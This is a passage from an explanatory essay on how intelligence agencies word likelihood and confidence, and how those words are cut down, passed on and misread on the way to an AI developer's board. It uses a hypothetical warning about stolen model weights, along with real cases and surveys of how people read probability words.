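- Refine the idea itself, because analysts borrowed it from statistics and lost the formulas behind it along the way.
- Replace the levels with some other way of expressing uncertainty.
- Do nothing.

They recommended none of the four options and asked readers for their opinions. They leaned against the simplest option, better guidance, because it can only work if the underlying idea is sound, and they saw signs that the idea itself was the problem.

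### How far the estimate would move

In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) argued that analysts should use confidence to tell decision-makers how much an estimate might shift if new information came in, which they called the estimate's responsiveness. The less further work is likely to change an estimate, the more confidence it deserves.

Suppose that two agencies each put the probability of a theft of Model X's weights at 60 per cent, and that the developer could check its access and traffic logs within a week. Each agency says what it would conclude from either result, and thinks the two results equally probable:

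| | Well-founded estimate | Thin estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability now | 60% | 60% |
| If the logs point to theft | 65% | 95% |
| If they point away from it | 55% | 25% |
| Average of the two results | 60% | 60% |

A developer that had to act immediately should treat the two warnings alike, because both put the probability of theft at 60 per cent. The difference between them matters if the developer can wait for the log review. The review would hardly change the first agency's view, but it would leave the second agency either nearly certain of the theft or with good reason to doubt it. How much this would help the developer depends on the consequences of acting and of waiting.

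The averages in the last row must equal today's estimate. If analysts expected the review to raise their estimate on average, they would already have grounds for a higher one. An executive can use this to check the sender's reasoning. Analysts who say "60 per cent now, and the logs will probably take us to 80 and certainly won't take us lower" contradict themselves.

The same logs can matter a lot to one agency and little to another because the agencies have different expectations of what the logs will show. The thin estimate implies that the logs would point to theft in about 79 per cent of cases in which a theft had happened (0.5 × 0.95 ÷ 0.60) and in about 6 per cent of cases in which it hadn't (0.5 × 0.05 ÷ 0.40). For the well-founded estimate, the corresponding figures are 54 and 44 per cent, so the logs would barely separate the two cases. This makes sense if the agency with the well-founded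 estimate already knows most of what the logs contain, perhaps because the developer's cloud provider has handed over the same traffic records. The review would then mostly repeat evidence its analysts have already counted.

The search for Osama bin Laden offers a similar contrast. In spring 2011, American officials suspected that he was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagined three briefings for President Obama, in each of which analysts put the probability that he was there at 70 per cent. In the first, analysts had run out of ways to learn more, and another month of study would leave their estimate at 60, 70 or 80 per cent. In the second, new information might raise the estimate to 80 per cent or lower it to 50, with a small chance of learning that he was not there. In the third, there was an even chance of a definite answer within the month. The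 president would have had little reason to wait in the first case but a strong reason in the third.

This reading differs from the official one because an estimate may rest on poor evidence and still be unlikely to change, if no better evidence is available. By April 2011 the analysts had apparently exhausted almost every means of studying the Abbottabad compound. On the council's definitions they might have reported low or moderate confidence, yet they had little reason to expect their estimate to change. A developer whose logs have been lost could be in the same position, with a poorly supported estimate of 60 per cent that no review can improve. An executive can't tell from "moderate confidence" whether better evidence is available, and has to ask the sender what evidence would change the estimate, in which direction and by when.

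The two readings also explain a disagreement about near-certain judgments. Researchers at the National Intelligence University gave an example of a nonsensical statement: a low-confidence judgment that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia. But Michael Hayden, then CIA director, gave President Bush a very similar judgment in 2007 about a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. Friedman and Zeckhauser recount from Hayden's memoir that he was sure the reactor belonged to a weapons programme ("Of course it is") but gave the judgment only low confidence because his agency couldn't find any other part of such a programme.

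Hayden's pairing of near-certainty with low confidence is coherent if confidence is a rating of the evidence. A doctor can be almost sure that a patient doesn't have a rare disease before running any tests, because the disease is rare. The pairing is nearly impossible if low confidence means that new information would probably change the estimate a lot, because an estimate close to 100 per cent can't move far on average. Learning the truth would move a 60 per cent estimate by an average of 48 points (0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60), but a 95 per cent estimate by only 9.5 (0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 95). An agency could give a developer a warning like Hayden's if it considered theft almost certain because the target is valuable and poorly defended, but had seen no trace of the theft.

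### Four misreadings of "moderate confidence"

"Moderate" is the middle of three steps, so many readers take it to mean an even chance. An executive who then combines the two sentences about Model X makes a larger error. Multiplying 67.5 per cent, the middle of the "likely" band, by 50 per cent gives about 34 per cent, which ICD 203's scale calls "unlikely", even though the sender wrote "likely". Researchers who tested this kind of reading found that words for confidence moved people's estimates up or down more than they widened or narrowed the range around them, although only the range should have changed.

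Experienced readers also fall back on even odds when the same figures express both likelihood and doubt. Obama's advisers gave him probabilities of 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent, among others, that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound. Friedman and Zeckhauser calculated that these four average 69 per cent, but Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion" and settled on about fifty-fifty. A simple average is right only if every adviser deserves equal weight. There were reasons to doubt both the highest figure, which came from the leader of the team that had been hunting bin Laden, and the lowest, which came from a group ordered to argue against the evidence, but neither reason makes 50 the natural answer. Even James Clapper, who later signed the 2015 directive, described the advisers' figures as percentages "of confidence".

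Readers with some training in statistics may think of a confidence interval, such as the "plus or minus 3 per cent" beside an opinion poll. Wheaton thought this reading came closest to what the agencies intended, although he could not make it fit the sentences in the Iran estimate. A pollster calculates the margin from the size of a random sample, but analysts assessing a theft have no sample from which to calculate one, so "moderate" confidence doesn't correspond to any number of percentage points. The width of the "likely" band also stays the same whether confidence is high or low.

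A wide range also doesn't make an event less probable. Friedman and Zeckhauser asked their readers to imagine two urns, one with 40 red marbles in a hundred and the other with 80. Somebody who picks an urn at random and draws one marble has a 60 per cent chance of red (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.80), the same as with a single urn containing 60 red marbles. Most people still prefer to bet on known odds, and they tend to adjust uncertain figures towards caution, in a direction that depends on what they fear. An official who hopes that bin Laden is in the compound lowers the figure to avoid disappointment, while an official who fears an attack raises it. A security chief and a finance director could read the same warning about Model X and adjust it in opposite directions, though their different concerns belong in the decision about what to do.

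To a company's board, "moderate confidence" can easily sound as if the analysts don't quite want to stand behind their own warning. Official guidance has encouraged this reading. When Cardillo separated confidence from likelihood in 2013, he described confidence as the analyst's degree of conviction, which mainly reflected trust in the sources. But conviction is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Wheaton noted that people feel surer as they collect more information, but that beyond a certain point they only fit new facts to what they already believe and are right no more often. An analyst who relies on a single good informant may also be fully committed to both the judgment that a theft is likely and the moderate confidence rating attached to it.

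The remaining misreading is to treat a theft as "not proven" until somebody has high confidence in it. This is the standard of a criminal court, where jurors need sound evidence as well as a strong belief in guilt. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider that standard reasonable for some political decisions. Bush had justified pre-emptive force only against imminent threats. After Hayden's briefing, he said that low confidence made it very difficult to justify a strike on the Syrian reactor, which Israel destroyed later that year. He also lost little by waiting, because the reactor was years from producing material for a weapon.

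A developer can revoke an administrator's credentials because a theft is likely, even if the evidence would not persuade a court, since doing so doesn't judge anyone guilty. The quality of the evidence matters much more before the developer publicly accuses a foreign state or dismisses an employee, because those steps could harm someone innocent.

### What officers and novices made of confidence

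Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether confidence is too abstract to help decision-makers, as these misreadings might suggest. They surveyed 223 officials at the National War College, where American military officers and civilian security staff study in mid-career. About a third were civilians and an eighth were officers from other countries. The response rate was 88 per cent, unusually high for a survey of senior professionals.

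The officials read about three decisions: a raid to free hostages, a drone strike on a suspected terrorist, and restrictions on air travel after reports of a plot. Each description gave a probability that the intelligence was right, for example that the hostages were in the compound. The researchers randomly chose between two values 15 points apart, such as 60 and 75 per cent. They then varied three other statements, each of which described one part of what people mean by confidence:

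- whether the analysts had little or a great deal of reliable evidence
- whether they disagreed slightly or significantly about the probability
- whether further investigation could substantially change their assessment

On a seven-point scale, the officials rated whether decision-makers should approve the action, whether they should first gather more information, whether acting would be ethically problematic, and whether it would be hard to defend to the public.

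They used all of it. A higher probability, less disagreement and an estimate that was unlikely to change each made them more willing to approve the action. More reliable evidence did too, although that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). The possibility of learning more mattered most where it should, with an effect on willingness to wait twice as large as on any of the other three ratings. The officials combined it with disagreement in a sensible way, as their average support for gathering more information shows:

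| | Assessment could change | Assessment unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree significantly | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts largely agree | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Officials were much more willing to act when the analysts agreed, but only if there was little more to learn. If there was more to learn, most wanted to wait, and disagreement among the analysts made no measurable difference. The researchers had expected disagreement to matter most for ethics and public opinion, but it did not.

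Untrained people could tell the same ideas apart when making their own estimates. Friedman and Zeckhauser recruited 1,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays users for small tasks, and asked each of them ten political questions, such as how likely Congress was to pass gun control legislation by the end of 2016. After each estimate, participants rated on a five-point scale how much reliable information supported it, how far reasonable people could differ, and how much further study might change it. They gave all three the same score only 17 per cent of the time, and in a quarter of cases the highest and lowest scores were at least three points apart.

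The differences were systematic. For instance, participants thought that their answers about gun control were especially unlikely to change, and that they had unusually little reliable information about whether al-Qaeda's leader would be killed or captured. On 19 of the 20 questions, ratings departed significantly from what participants' other ratings would have predicted.

This is encouraging, but neither test used the labels "high", "moderate" and "low". The officials at the War College read a separate plain statement about each part of confidence, so they had no label to confuse with a probability. The results therefore can't show that the officials would have understood "moderate confidence", but they make it more plausible that the label is the problem and that readers could understand the ideas if analysts spelled them out. The scenarios were also short, with nothing at stake for the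 reader, and an AI company's directors know less about intelligence than colonels do.

### One judgment, two confidence levels

In January 2017 the CIA, the FBI and the NSA published a joint assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 US presidential election. All three agencies judged that Vladimir Putin and the Russian government had aspired to help Donald Trump's chances when possible by discrediting Hillary Clinton. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence in this judgment, and the NSA had moderate confidence.

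Readers could easily mistake the NSA's moderate confidence for partial dissent. Its director, Michael Rogers, told senators that May that he still supported the judgment but that it lacked the level of sourcing behind the others. He was describing the evidence, which is what a confidence level is for. The mistake was tempting because the assessment attached no likelihood term to this judgment, so readers who wanted to know how probable it was had only "high" and "moderate" to go by. If the agencies had added a sentence such as "we consider this very likely", the NSA's rating would have looked much less like a vote against the conclusion.

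The difference became a political issue in July 2025, when CIA director John Ratcliffe declassified a review of how the agencies had prepared the assessment and presented it as proof that senior officials had "manipulated" intelligence to target Trump. The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, by the retired CIA executive Brian O'Neill, disputed this. O'Neill wrote that the review described a rushed process, heavy involvement from the agencies' leaders, and arguments over judgments based on imperfect sources, but that it also affirmed strong adherence to analytic standards and did not repudiate the finding that Russia interfered. He openly criticizes the administration's treatment of the CIA, so his summary shouldn't be the last word on the review. But he is right that weak sourcing can be a good reason to lower a confidence level without being a reason to reject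 the judgment.

### "Low confidence" in the headlines

American agencies have also disagreed for years about how the COVID-19 pandemic began, and most of their published judgments carry the same confidence level:

| Date | Agency | Favoured origin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council | Natural exposure to an infected animal | Low |
| August 2021 | One agency, later identified as the FBI | Laboratory incident | Moderate |
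| February 2023 | Department of Energy | Laboratory incident | Low |
| January 2025 | CIA | Research-related | Low |

Both answers in this table are marked "low confidence," which means that the agencies had thin, fragmentary or doubtful evidence for whichever origin they preferred. It cannot mean that an answer is improbable, because the agencies would then be calling both origins improbable.

The wording also strayed from the agencies' own rule against putting a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence. The public summary of August 2021 stated "with low confidence" that natural exposure had "most likely" caused the first infection. ICD 203's scale does not include "most likely", which only ranks one explanation above the others. An analyst could use it for an explanation with a probability of 45 per cent if every alternative were less likely.

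Headlines can report a judgment without its confidence level. In February 2023 a *Wall Street Journal* headline reported that the Energy Department now considered a laboratory leak the most likely origin of Covid-19, but only the article mentioned the department's low confidence. When the CIA changed its position in January 2025, a *New York Times* headline reported that the agency now favoured the lab leak theory, again without the confidence level. The Associated Press headline included the CIA's low confidence in its own finding.

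All three headlines were accurate about which explanation the agency preferred, but without the confidence level, readers could easily conclude that investigators had found something new. According to the Associated Press, the CIA changed its assessment after re-examining intelligence it already had, not because of new intelligence. When analysts start near an even chance, a small adjustment is enough to change the headline. If an agency raises its estimate for one explanation from 48 to 52 per cent, it now favours that explanation even though its view has hardly changed.

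## How the wording changes between the analyst and the executive

A warning of weight theft is shortened by several people in turn before it reaches a slide for the company's board, which has about as much room as a headline. They include the official who decides what may leave the classified system, the person who contacts the developer, and the developer's security chief. American directives restrict what the officials may change, but no comparable rules bind anyone inside the company.

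Suppose that the classified assessment behind the invented warning about Model X reads:

> We assess that a state-linked actor likely copied the weights of Model X in September. We have moderate confidence in this judgment, which rests on one well-placed source and incomplete traffic records. It is less likely that the actor copied only an older model stored on the same servers. One agency considers the chances roughly even because it doubts that the source had direct access.

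A reader of this paragraph can see how likely the theft is, what the evidence is, what else might have happened and why one agency disagrees.

### What a tearline leaves out

An agency can send people without a security clearance a tearline, a version of the classified report rewritten to protect its sources and methods. ODNI's 2012 directive *Tearline Production and Dissemination* (ICD 209) requires the facts and judgments in a tearline to be consistent with the original. The writer may leave out counterintelligence information, information that foreign governments provided under restrictions, and anything that identifies a source. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights, much of the evidence is likely to fall into these categories.

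A cautious official would therefore cut the informant, the traffic records and the dissent about the informant's access. The official might also cut the alternative explanation, because it shows how much the agency knows about the servers. That would leave the invented warning as the developer first received it, with one sentence for the likelihood and one for the confidence level.

Both sentences agree with the original, but they no longer tell the developer that the copying happened in September, so its security team can't tell which logs to read first. Leaving out the dissent barely affects the probability. If three agencies put it at 70 per cent and the dissenter at 50, the average is 65 per cent, which is still "likely". Leaving out the dissenter's reason matters more, because the whole judgment would weaken if the informant had only heard about the theft second-hand.

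In 2017 ODNI added a more specific rule in *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (ICD 208). When officials remove secrets from a report, its "facts, judgments, confidence levels, and probabilistic language must be congruent" with the classified version. An official who changed "likely" to "very likely" would clearly break this rule. It is less clear whether the official may drop the sentence giving the confidence level, since leaving it out contradicts nothing. ICD 208 also requires every analytic product to meet the standards of ICD 203, but neither directive settles whether a two-sentence tearline counts as a product of its own.

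Some tearlines come from raw reports that nobody has evaluated, such as a tip from a volunteer. If such a report identifies a specific American person, target, location or method of attack, the agency must issue an unclassified tearline that indicates how credible the source is. ICD 209 provides two labels:

- "undetermined", when there isn't enough information to judge the source
- "potentially credible", when the agency has a basis for judging the source credible

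The second label, "potentially credible", sounds more doubtful than its definition, so an executive could easily take it as a polite dismissal. Both labels rate the source and don't indicate how probable the theft is, because an honest informant with a good record can still pass on a false rumour. If the agency later revises its view of the source, it has to tell the recipients of the tearline promptly.

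ICD 209 generally requires agencies to issue threat reports with a tearline. It exempts some documents with tight distribution controls, including National Intelligence Estimates and finished all-source assessments, so someone may have to request a tearline for the most carefully weighed judgments. Agencies generally have seven days to answer a routine request and 24 hours to answer an urgent one, which must involve an imminent threat to Americans or the country. The requesting agency may propose wording for a particular recipient, but the agency that wrote the report must approve it. The FBI could therefore request a tearline that points the developer to September.

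### The notice or the phone call

Some channels between the government and a developer do not require a stated likelihood. The intelligence agencies' *Duty to Warn* directive, ICD 191, covers impending threats to kill, seriously injure or kidnap people, so a theft of weights alone would not trigger it.

The FBI notifies companies when it learns during an investigation that somebody has broken into their systems. ICD 209 has a law enforcement exemption like ICD 203's, so agents on a purely criminal case can describe what they found in ordinary words. If the notification passes on a judgment from an intelligence agency, that judgment should already contain a likelihood term.

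A newer channel is still being set up. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the NSA and other agencies to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days to help protect the most advanced American AI technologies, including from distillation. According to the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the partners may share threat intelligence, vet personnel and run joint exercises in attacking AI systems. The memorandum sets no rules for how agencies word what they share.

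| Channel | Could it carry a warning of weight theft? | Likelihood or confidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic product shared with a company (ICD 208) | Yes, if law and policy allow | Both, because ICD 203 applies, although the labels "high", "moderate" and "low" are optional |
| Tearline (ICD 209) | Yes | None of its own, but the wording must match the original; source credibility for unevaluated threats |
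| Duty to warn (ICD 191) | Only if somebody is also in physical danger | Not relevant to theft alone |
| FBI notification from a purely criminal investigation | Yes | Neither, under ICD 203 or ICD 209 |
| Partnership under the June 2026 memorandum | Yes | Neither in the memorandum itself |

The first contact may well be a phone call. Suppose that an FBI agent reads the two sentences about Model X aloud to the developer's duty officer, who writes down:

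> FBI says a foreign government probably has the Model X weights.

"Probably" is a fair substitute, because "probable" and "likely" cover the same range in ICD 203. The rest of the note is less accurate. A "state-linked actor" might be a criminal group that sells to a government, and the government might not have received anything yet. The FBI may only have passed on another agency's judgment, so the developer could later question people who have never seen the evidence. The officer left out the confidence sentence because they didn't know what to do with it.

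A consultant told a 2020 conference on analytic standards that in-person briefings and one-on-one conversations often work better than written products alone. In a conversation, the developer can ask whether the agency has its own evidence and what period the evidence covers. But without a written text as well, the developer cannot check its notes against what the agency said.

### The security chief's summary and the board slide

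The security chief now has the officer's note and the results of a first search. The summary for the chief executive reads:

> The government believes that a foreign state has copied Model X. We have found no sign of this in our logs.

"Believes" has replaced "probably", so the reader can no longer tell a 55 per cent chance from a 95 per cent one. The second sentence is true, but it makes the theft seem less likely without indicating how much the search could have found. If the relevant logs are kept for only 30 days and the search took place in November, no sign of a copy made in September could have survived. Nobody at the company can notice this, because the month of the suspected copying was in the classified paragraph but not in the tearline.

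Participants at the 2020 conference, which ODNI sponsored, discussed how far analysts' habits carry over into companies. According to the published report, CENTRA Technology's *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards* (2020), they thought that the ideas behind ICD 203 also apply in business, but that the standards are voluntary and unenforceable outside government. One consultancy found that its clients accepted 80 to 90 per cent of the standards it proposed without changes.

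Analysts at banks adapted ODNI's standards into a list of 14. They added a rule that analysis should appear only if it helps the bottom line. They dropped as unnecessary the standard on consistency, which asks analysts to explain whether a judgment has changed since their last report. Under the banks' version, a security chief could move a theft from "unlikely" to "likely" between two monthly reports without pointing out the change. The banks kept the analysis of alternatives, because treating every suspicious transaction as criminal could cost them money.

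Disney's threat analysis team, which had six analysts, reported that its decision-makers cared more about the bottom line than about alternative explanations. The team therefore focused on ways to reduce risk instead of yes-or-no answers, and delivered its products in four hours to seven days. This is a reasonable way to serve an executive, but if a security chief works the same way, the possibility that the thief copied only an older model is among the first details left out. The report records what a few practitioners said at one conference, so it gives examples of how companies adapt the standards but doesn't measure how often they do.

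The summary then becomes one line on a board slide:

> Model X: theft by foreign state. Unconfirmed. Risk rating: amber.

This line both overstates and understates the warning. "Theft by foreign state" sounds like an established fact. "Unconfirmed" suggests a rumour that nobody has examined, although analysts judged the theft more likely than not. "Amber" usually combines the probability of an event with the damage it would do, so a likely minor incident and an unlikely disaster can get the same colour. An ODNI official told the conference that commercial readers usually understand analysis better in graphics, especially when it contains numbers, but a traffic-light rating has no number.

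### Private threat reports and the number in the confidence field

A security firm's report may reach the developer without passing through the government, in which case the firm's own definitions matter. CrowdStrike, for example, has published reports with definitions of high, moderate and low confidence that closely resemble the National Intelligence Council's. Other firms use the same labels without defining them. Even a buyer with professional analysts may not be able to check a vendor's reports. Disney's team judged vendors by how openly they explained their methods, but did not always have time to compare the vendors' products with other sources.

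Firms also exchange threat information directly between computers, often in STIX 2.1, a data format published by the standards body OASIS. A STIX record may have a confidence field, which takes a whole number from 0 to 100. The specification defines it as the creator's confidence that the information is correct, and an appendix converts several common scales into such a number. One of them is ICD 203's likelihood scale:

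| What the analyst wrote | Type of statement | Number in the confidence field |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Likelihood | 70 |
| Medium | Confidence level | 50 |

The format thus puts probability and confidence into one field. A reader who sees only the number 70 cannot tell whether the sender thinks a theft is 70 per cent likely or has fairly good evidence for a judgment whose probability is not stated. The sender of the warning about Model X has to choose which of its two sentences the number should represent.

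Converting the number back into words can introduce further errors. In the appendix's table of low, medium and high confidence, every number from 70 up means "high". If the sender enters 70 for "likely" and the developer's software uses that table, a warning with moderate confidence will be shown as high confidence. The appendix's likelihood bands also differ from those in ICD 203, with "likely" running from 60 to 79. An analyst who puts the chance of a theft at 57 per cent would write "likely" under ICD 203, but software that receives the number 57 could display it as "roughly even chance". A sender can avoid these errors by writing out both sentences in the record's free-text description, but software that sorts incoming records by number will not use that text.

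### Two government texts about distillation

Two American documents from 2026 about distillation are the closest public texts to a warning of weight theft. They show how officials word claims about theft from AI companies, though neither accuses anyone of copying weights.

The first text is NSTM-4, a memorandum that Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed on 23 April 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), he addressed it to the heads of executive departments and agencies. It was therefore not addressed to AI companies, although the administration promised to share information with them. The second text is AA26-251A, a public advisory of 8 September 2026 in which the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies and recommended countermeasures to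 American developers.

The main claims in the two texts differ in how much certainty their authors expressed:

| Text | Claim | How the authors expressed certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Memo | Foreign entities, mainly based in China, are running industrial-scale distillation campaigns | "has information indicating" |
| Memo | The campaigns use tens of thousands of proxy accounts and extract capabilities | Plain statement |
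| Memo | The resulting models do not match the original's full performance | Plain statement |
| Advisory | Six named companies extracted billions of tokens from American models | Plain statement |
| Advisory | The Chinese government was aware of this | "Likely" |
| Advisory | Distillation is the core of the companies' AI development | The scale and sophistication "indicate" it |
| Advisory | DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading | Plain statement |

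Only one of the seven claims has a likelihood term from ICD 203's scale, and none has a confidence level.

The memo's opening claim, which PC Gamer quoted from the Financial Times, describes the government's information without making a judgment. Elsewhere in the memo, in a sentence quoted by Asia Times, Kratsios wrote that "these coordinated campaigns systematically extract capabilities from American AI models", which treats the campaigns' existence as settled. Quoting that sentence accurately still makes the government sound more certain than the opening claim does.

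OpenAI worded one claim more carefully in a February letter to members of a House committee, reporting evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" (Defense One, 2026). Attempts can fail, so this wording did not commit OpenAI to the claim that DeepSeek had gained anything. In a warning of weight theft, the same distinction would separate an intruder who tried to reach the weights from one who took them.

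The advisory's only likelihood term, "likely", applies to the Chinese government's awareness. In their executive summary, the agencies wrote that "likely with Chinese government awareness", the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024. A quick reader might also apply "likely" to the extraction, which the agencies stated without qualification. If they used the word as ICD 203 defines it, they allowed for a chance of up to 45 per cent that Beijing did not know. They did not define it there, and ICD 203 does not bind CISA.

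NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) also leaves unclear what the Chinese government is supposed to have been aware of, which makes the stated likelihood imprecise. The summary links the government's awareness to the extraction by six companies, while the attribution section that follows describes the government as likely knowing that the whole "China-based AI sector" had turned to a distillation strategy. An official in Beijing could know about the strategy from news reports without knowing about any particular campaign. "Awareness" could also mean anything from one official with a file to a briefing for the leadership.

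A statement without a likelihood term can still be wrong. The agencies wrote that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled data from a list of American models. The list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until the end of September 2025, so either the dates or the list must be wrong. The mistake may be trivial and doesn't cast much doubt on the campaign as a whole, but it shows why a developer shouldn't take the absence of "likely" as a sign that somebody has checked every detail. Analysts who leave out a likelihood term may be certain, may consider the point a fact, or may not have thought about it.

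### How news reports restated them

Some writers kept the memo's caution. Just Security's legal analysis, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, repeated that the government "has information indicating" the campaigns. An Associated Press report in The New Indian Express, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, said Kratsios had "accused" foreign entities principally based in China. This correctly attributes the claim but omits the memo's wording about the evidence. The report also included the Chinese foreign ministry's response that the American claims were groundless.

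Other reports changed who did it or what they did. The headline of Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) blamed the country, although Kratsios had written about entities mainly based there. According to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), the government "has found" that China is running the campaigns, and foreign entities are "cracking into" American networks. The latter phrase describes distillation as a break-in, although a distiller never has to enter the internal network. A director who learned about the memo this way might ask the security chief to look for an intruder when the evidence would be in the customer records.

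The Next Web quoted Kratsios, who signed the memo, as saying that the United States "has evidence" of the campaigns. If the quotation is accurate, he, like the journalists, made the claim stronger than the memo did. The memo's word was "information," which may be an unchecked report, while "evidence" suggests support that has passed some test.

Most of the changes in coverage of the September advisory involved where the word "likely" appeared or whether it was kept. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) kept "likely" and added that the agencies "assess" it. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* reported that "the activity likely occurred with Chinese government awareness". The words are right, but "likely" now stands next to "occurred", so a hurried reader could conclude that the agencies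 were unsure whether the extraction happened. Asianet Newsable's *US agencies warn of China's 'industrial-scale' AI data extraction*, which came from a news agency, left out the Chinese government's role.

Headlines dropped the distinction between the companies and the state. The headline of Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* blamed the country, though the article kept the phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness". Townsend's (2026) SecurityWeek headline, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, also blamed the country, though the article's one-line description correctly refers to "China-based AI companies".

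Two reports went further on Beijing's role. TechRadar's *FBI, NSA warn Chinese AI companies like DeepSeek and Alibaba* acknowledged that the agencies did not say the companies had the government's "blessing", but suggested that this "could be read between the lines". CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* said that China's leaders tacitly encourage the practice but do not direct it. Encouragement goes beyond awareness, since a government can know about something and do nothing. CyberScoop also reported that the scale of the campaigns showed distillation to be a critical part of "China's AI industrial policy", whereas the agencies had called it the core of the companies' own model development. CyberScoop thus turned an uncertain judgment about what the government knew into a statement about its policy, and dropped the word "likely".

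## How readers turn words such as "likely" into numbers

Even if the word "likely" reaches a chief executive unchanged, the executive often has no scale to hand and must supply a number from everyday usage. Surveys suggest that most people put "likely" at 70 or 75 per cent, which is inside the American agencies' band of 55 to 80. People disagree far more about "possible". Experiments show that readers assign different numbers to the same word depending on the event it describes, how common they think that event is, and why they believe the speaker chose the word.

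### What people think the words mean

A survey asked 23 NATO officers, ranked from squadron leader to lieutenant general and already familiar with intelligence reports, to read sentences such as "It is highly likely that the Soviets will invade Czechoslovakia". The sentences differed only in their expression of likelihood. The officers gave the percentage they would attach to each sentence if they read it in an intelligence article.

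Scott Barclay and colleagues published the answers in 1977, in a decision analysis handbook for the US Department of Defense. Their chart marks each officer's answer with a dot and shades the ranges Kent proposed in 1964. Most officers read "better than even" similarly, but their answers to the other phrases generally varied widely. *Perception of Probability Words*, which reports a later online survey of the same phrases, quotes the handbook's conclusion that the officers clearly weren't using Kent's scale, although they were familiar with it. A developer's security chief who once worked in government may likewise know the official meaning of "likely" and still read it in the everyday sense.

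The handbook also describes an analyst who wrote that a cease-fire "could be broken within a week". When asked for a number, the analyst said 30 per cent. A colleague who had helped prepare the statement said 80 per cent. Until then, both had thought they agreed, as Kent's board had in 1951.

Mauboussin and Mauboussin (2018) surveyed 1,700 people from outside the intelligence and scientific communities and reported the results in *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?*, an article in Harvard Business Review, a magazine for managers. Ninety per cent of the answers for "likely" were between 55 and 90 per cent. The same share of answers for "real possibility" were between 20 and 80 per cent, and for "always" they were 90 per cent or higher. Women tended to give higher numbers than men. According to FlowingData's *how people interpret probability through words* (2018),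 the survey was open to the public, so the respondents were not necessarily managers or readers of the magazine.

A larger and more detailed set of answers comes from an online quiz by the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski. According to Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, more than 5,000 people took part. They compared pairs of phrases and then gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases in random order. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, tabulated the answers of 5,174 participants. Here are nine of the phrases beside the official ranges, with the lowest and highest tenth of answers left out of the last column:

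| Phrase | Official range | Median answer | Middle 80 per cent of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% (US) | 95% | 90–99% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% (British) | 90% | 75–95% |
| Likely | 55–80% (US) | 75% | 60–85% |
| Probable | 55–80% (US) | 75% | 60–85% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% (British) | 60% | 25–80% |
| Might happen | none | 40% | 15–60% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% (US) | 20% | 5–30% |
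| Improbable | 20–45% (US) | 10% | 1–30% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% (British) | 5% | 1–20% |

"Likely" and "probable" have the same median and the same spread, so the participants treated them as synonyms, as ICD 203 does. ICD 203 also gives "unlikely" and "improbable" the same probability range, but the typical participant put "improbable" at half the probability of "unlikely". An agency may therefore mislead the developer by swapping these two words, even though the directive allows it.

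Participants gave "likely" a somewhat higher probability than the American scale does, and "unlikely" a much lower one. An analyst who puts the chance of a theft at 40 per cent has to write "unlikely", which about nine in ten participants took to mean 30 per cent or less. If an agency raises its estimate by 12 points, from 44 to 56 per cent, it has to replace "unlikely" with "likely", and the typical reader's estimate rises by 55 points, from 20 to 75 per cent.

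Participants' estimates varied more for "realistic possibility" than for any other phrase in the quiz. They overestimated it more often than they underestimated it, and at least half put it at 60 per cent or higher, well above the official British range.

Most of the disagreement is between individuals, not countries. Kucharski found that Americans' estimates were higher than Britons' by a factor of about 1.03, and doubted that this would matter in practice. That difference would move an answer of 75 per cent by about two points, whereas the middle 80 per cent of answers for "likely" span 25 points, from 60 to 85 per cent. Two directors with ordinary readings of the word can therefore put the odds of theft at 3 to 2 and nearly 6 to 1, which differ by a factor of almost four.

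A smaller survey in 2019 produced results fairly close to the quiz's. Its 123 respondents, mostly undergraduates who answered a call on social media, gave a median of 70 per cent for both "likely" and "probable". The middle half of answers ran from 65 to 75 per cent for "likely" and from 60 to 75 for "probable". About 86 per cent of all answers ended in 0 or 5, and Kucharski saw the same habit in his quiz. People who hear "likely" seem to pick a convenient round figure such as 70 or 75, without necessarily weighing it against 65 or 80.

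### Why "possible" is the worst word in a warning

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compares language models with human norms from Mosteller and Youtz's synthesis of 20 earlier studies. People read "possible" as about 37 per cent on average, but their answers formed two groups, one close to zero and the other close to 50, so few people gave an answer near the average. The first group seems to take the word to mean "not excluded", which is what Kent meant by it, while the second seems to take it to mean "it could go either way".

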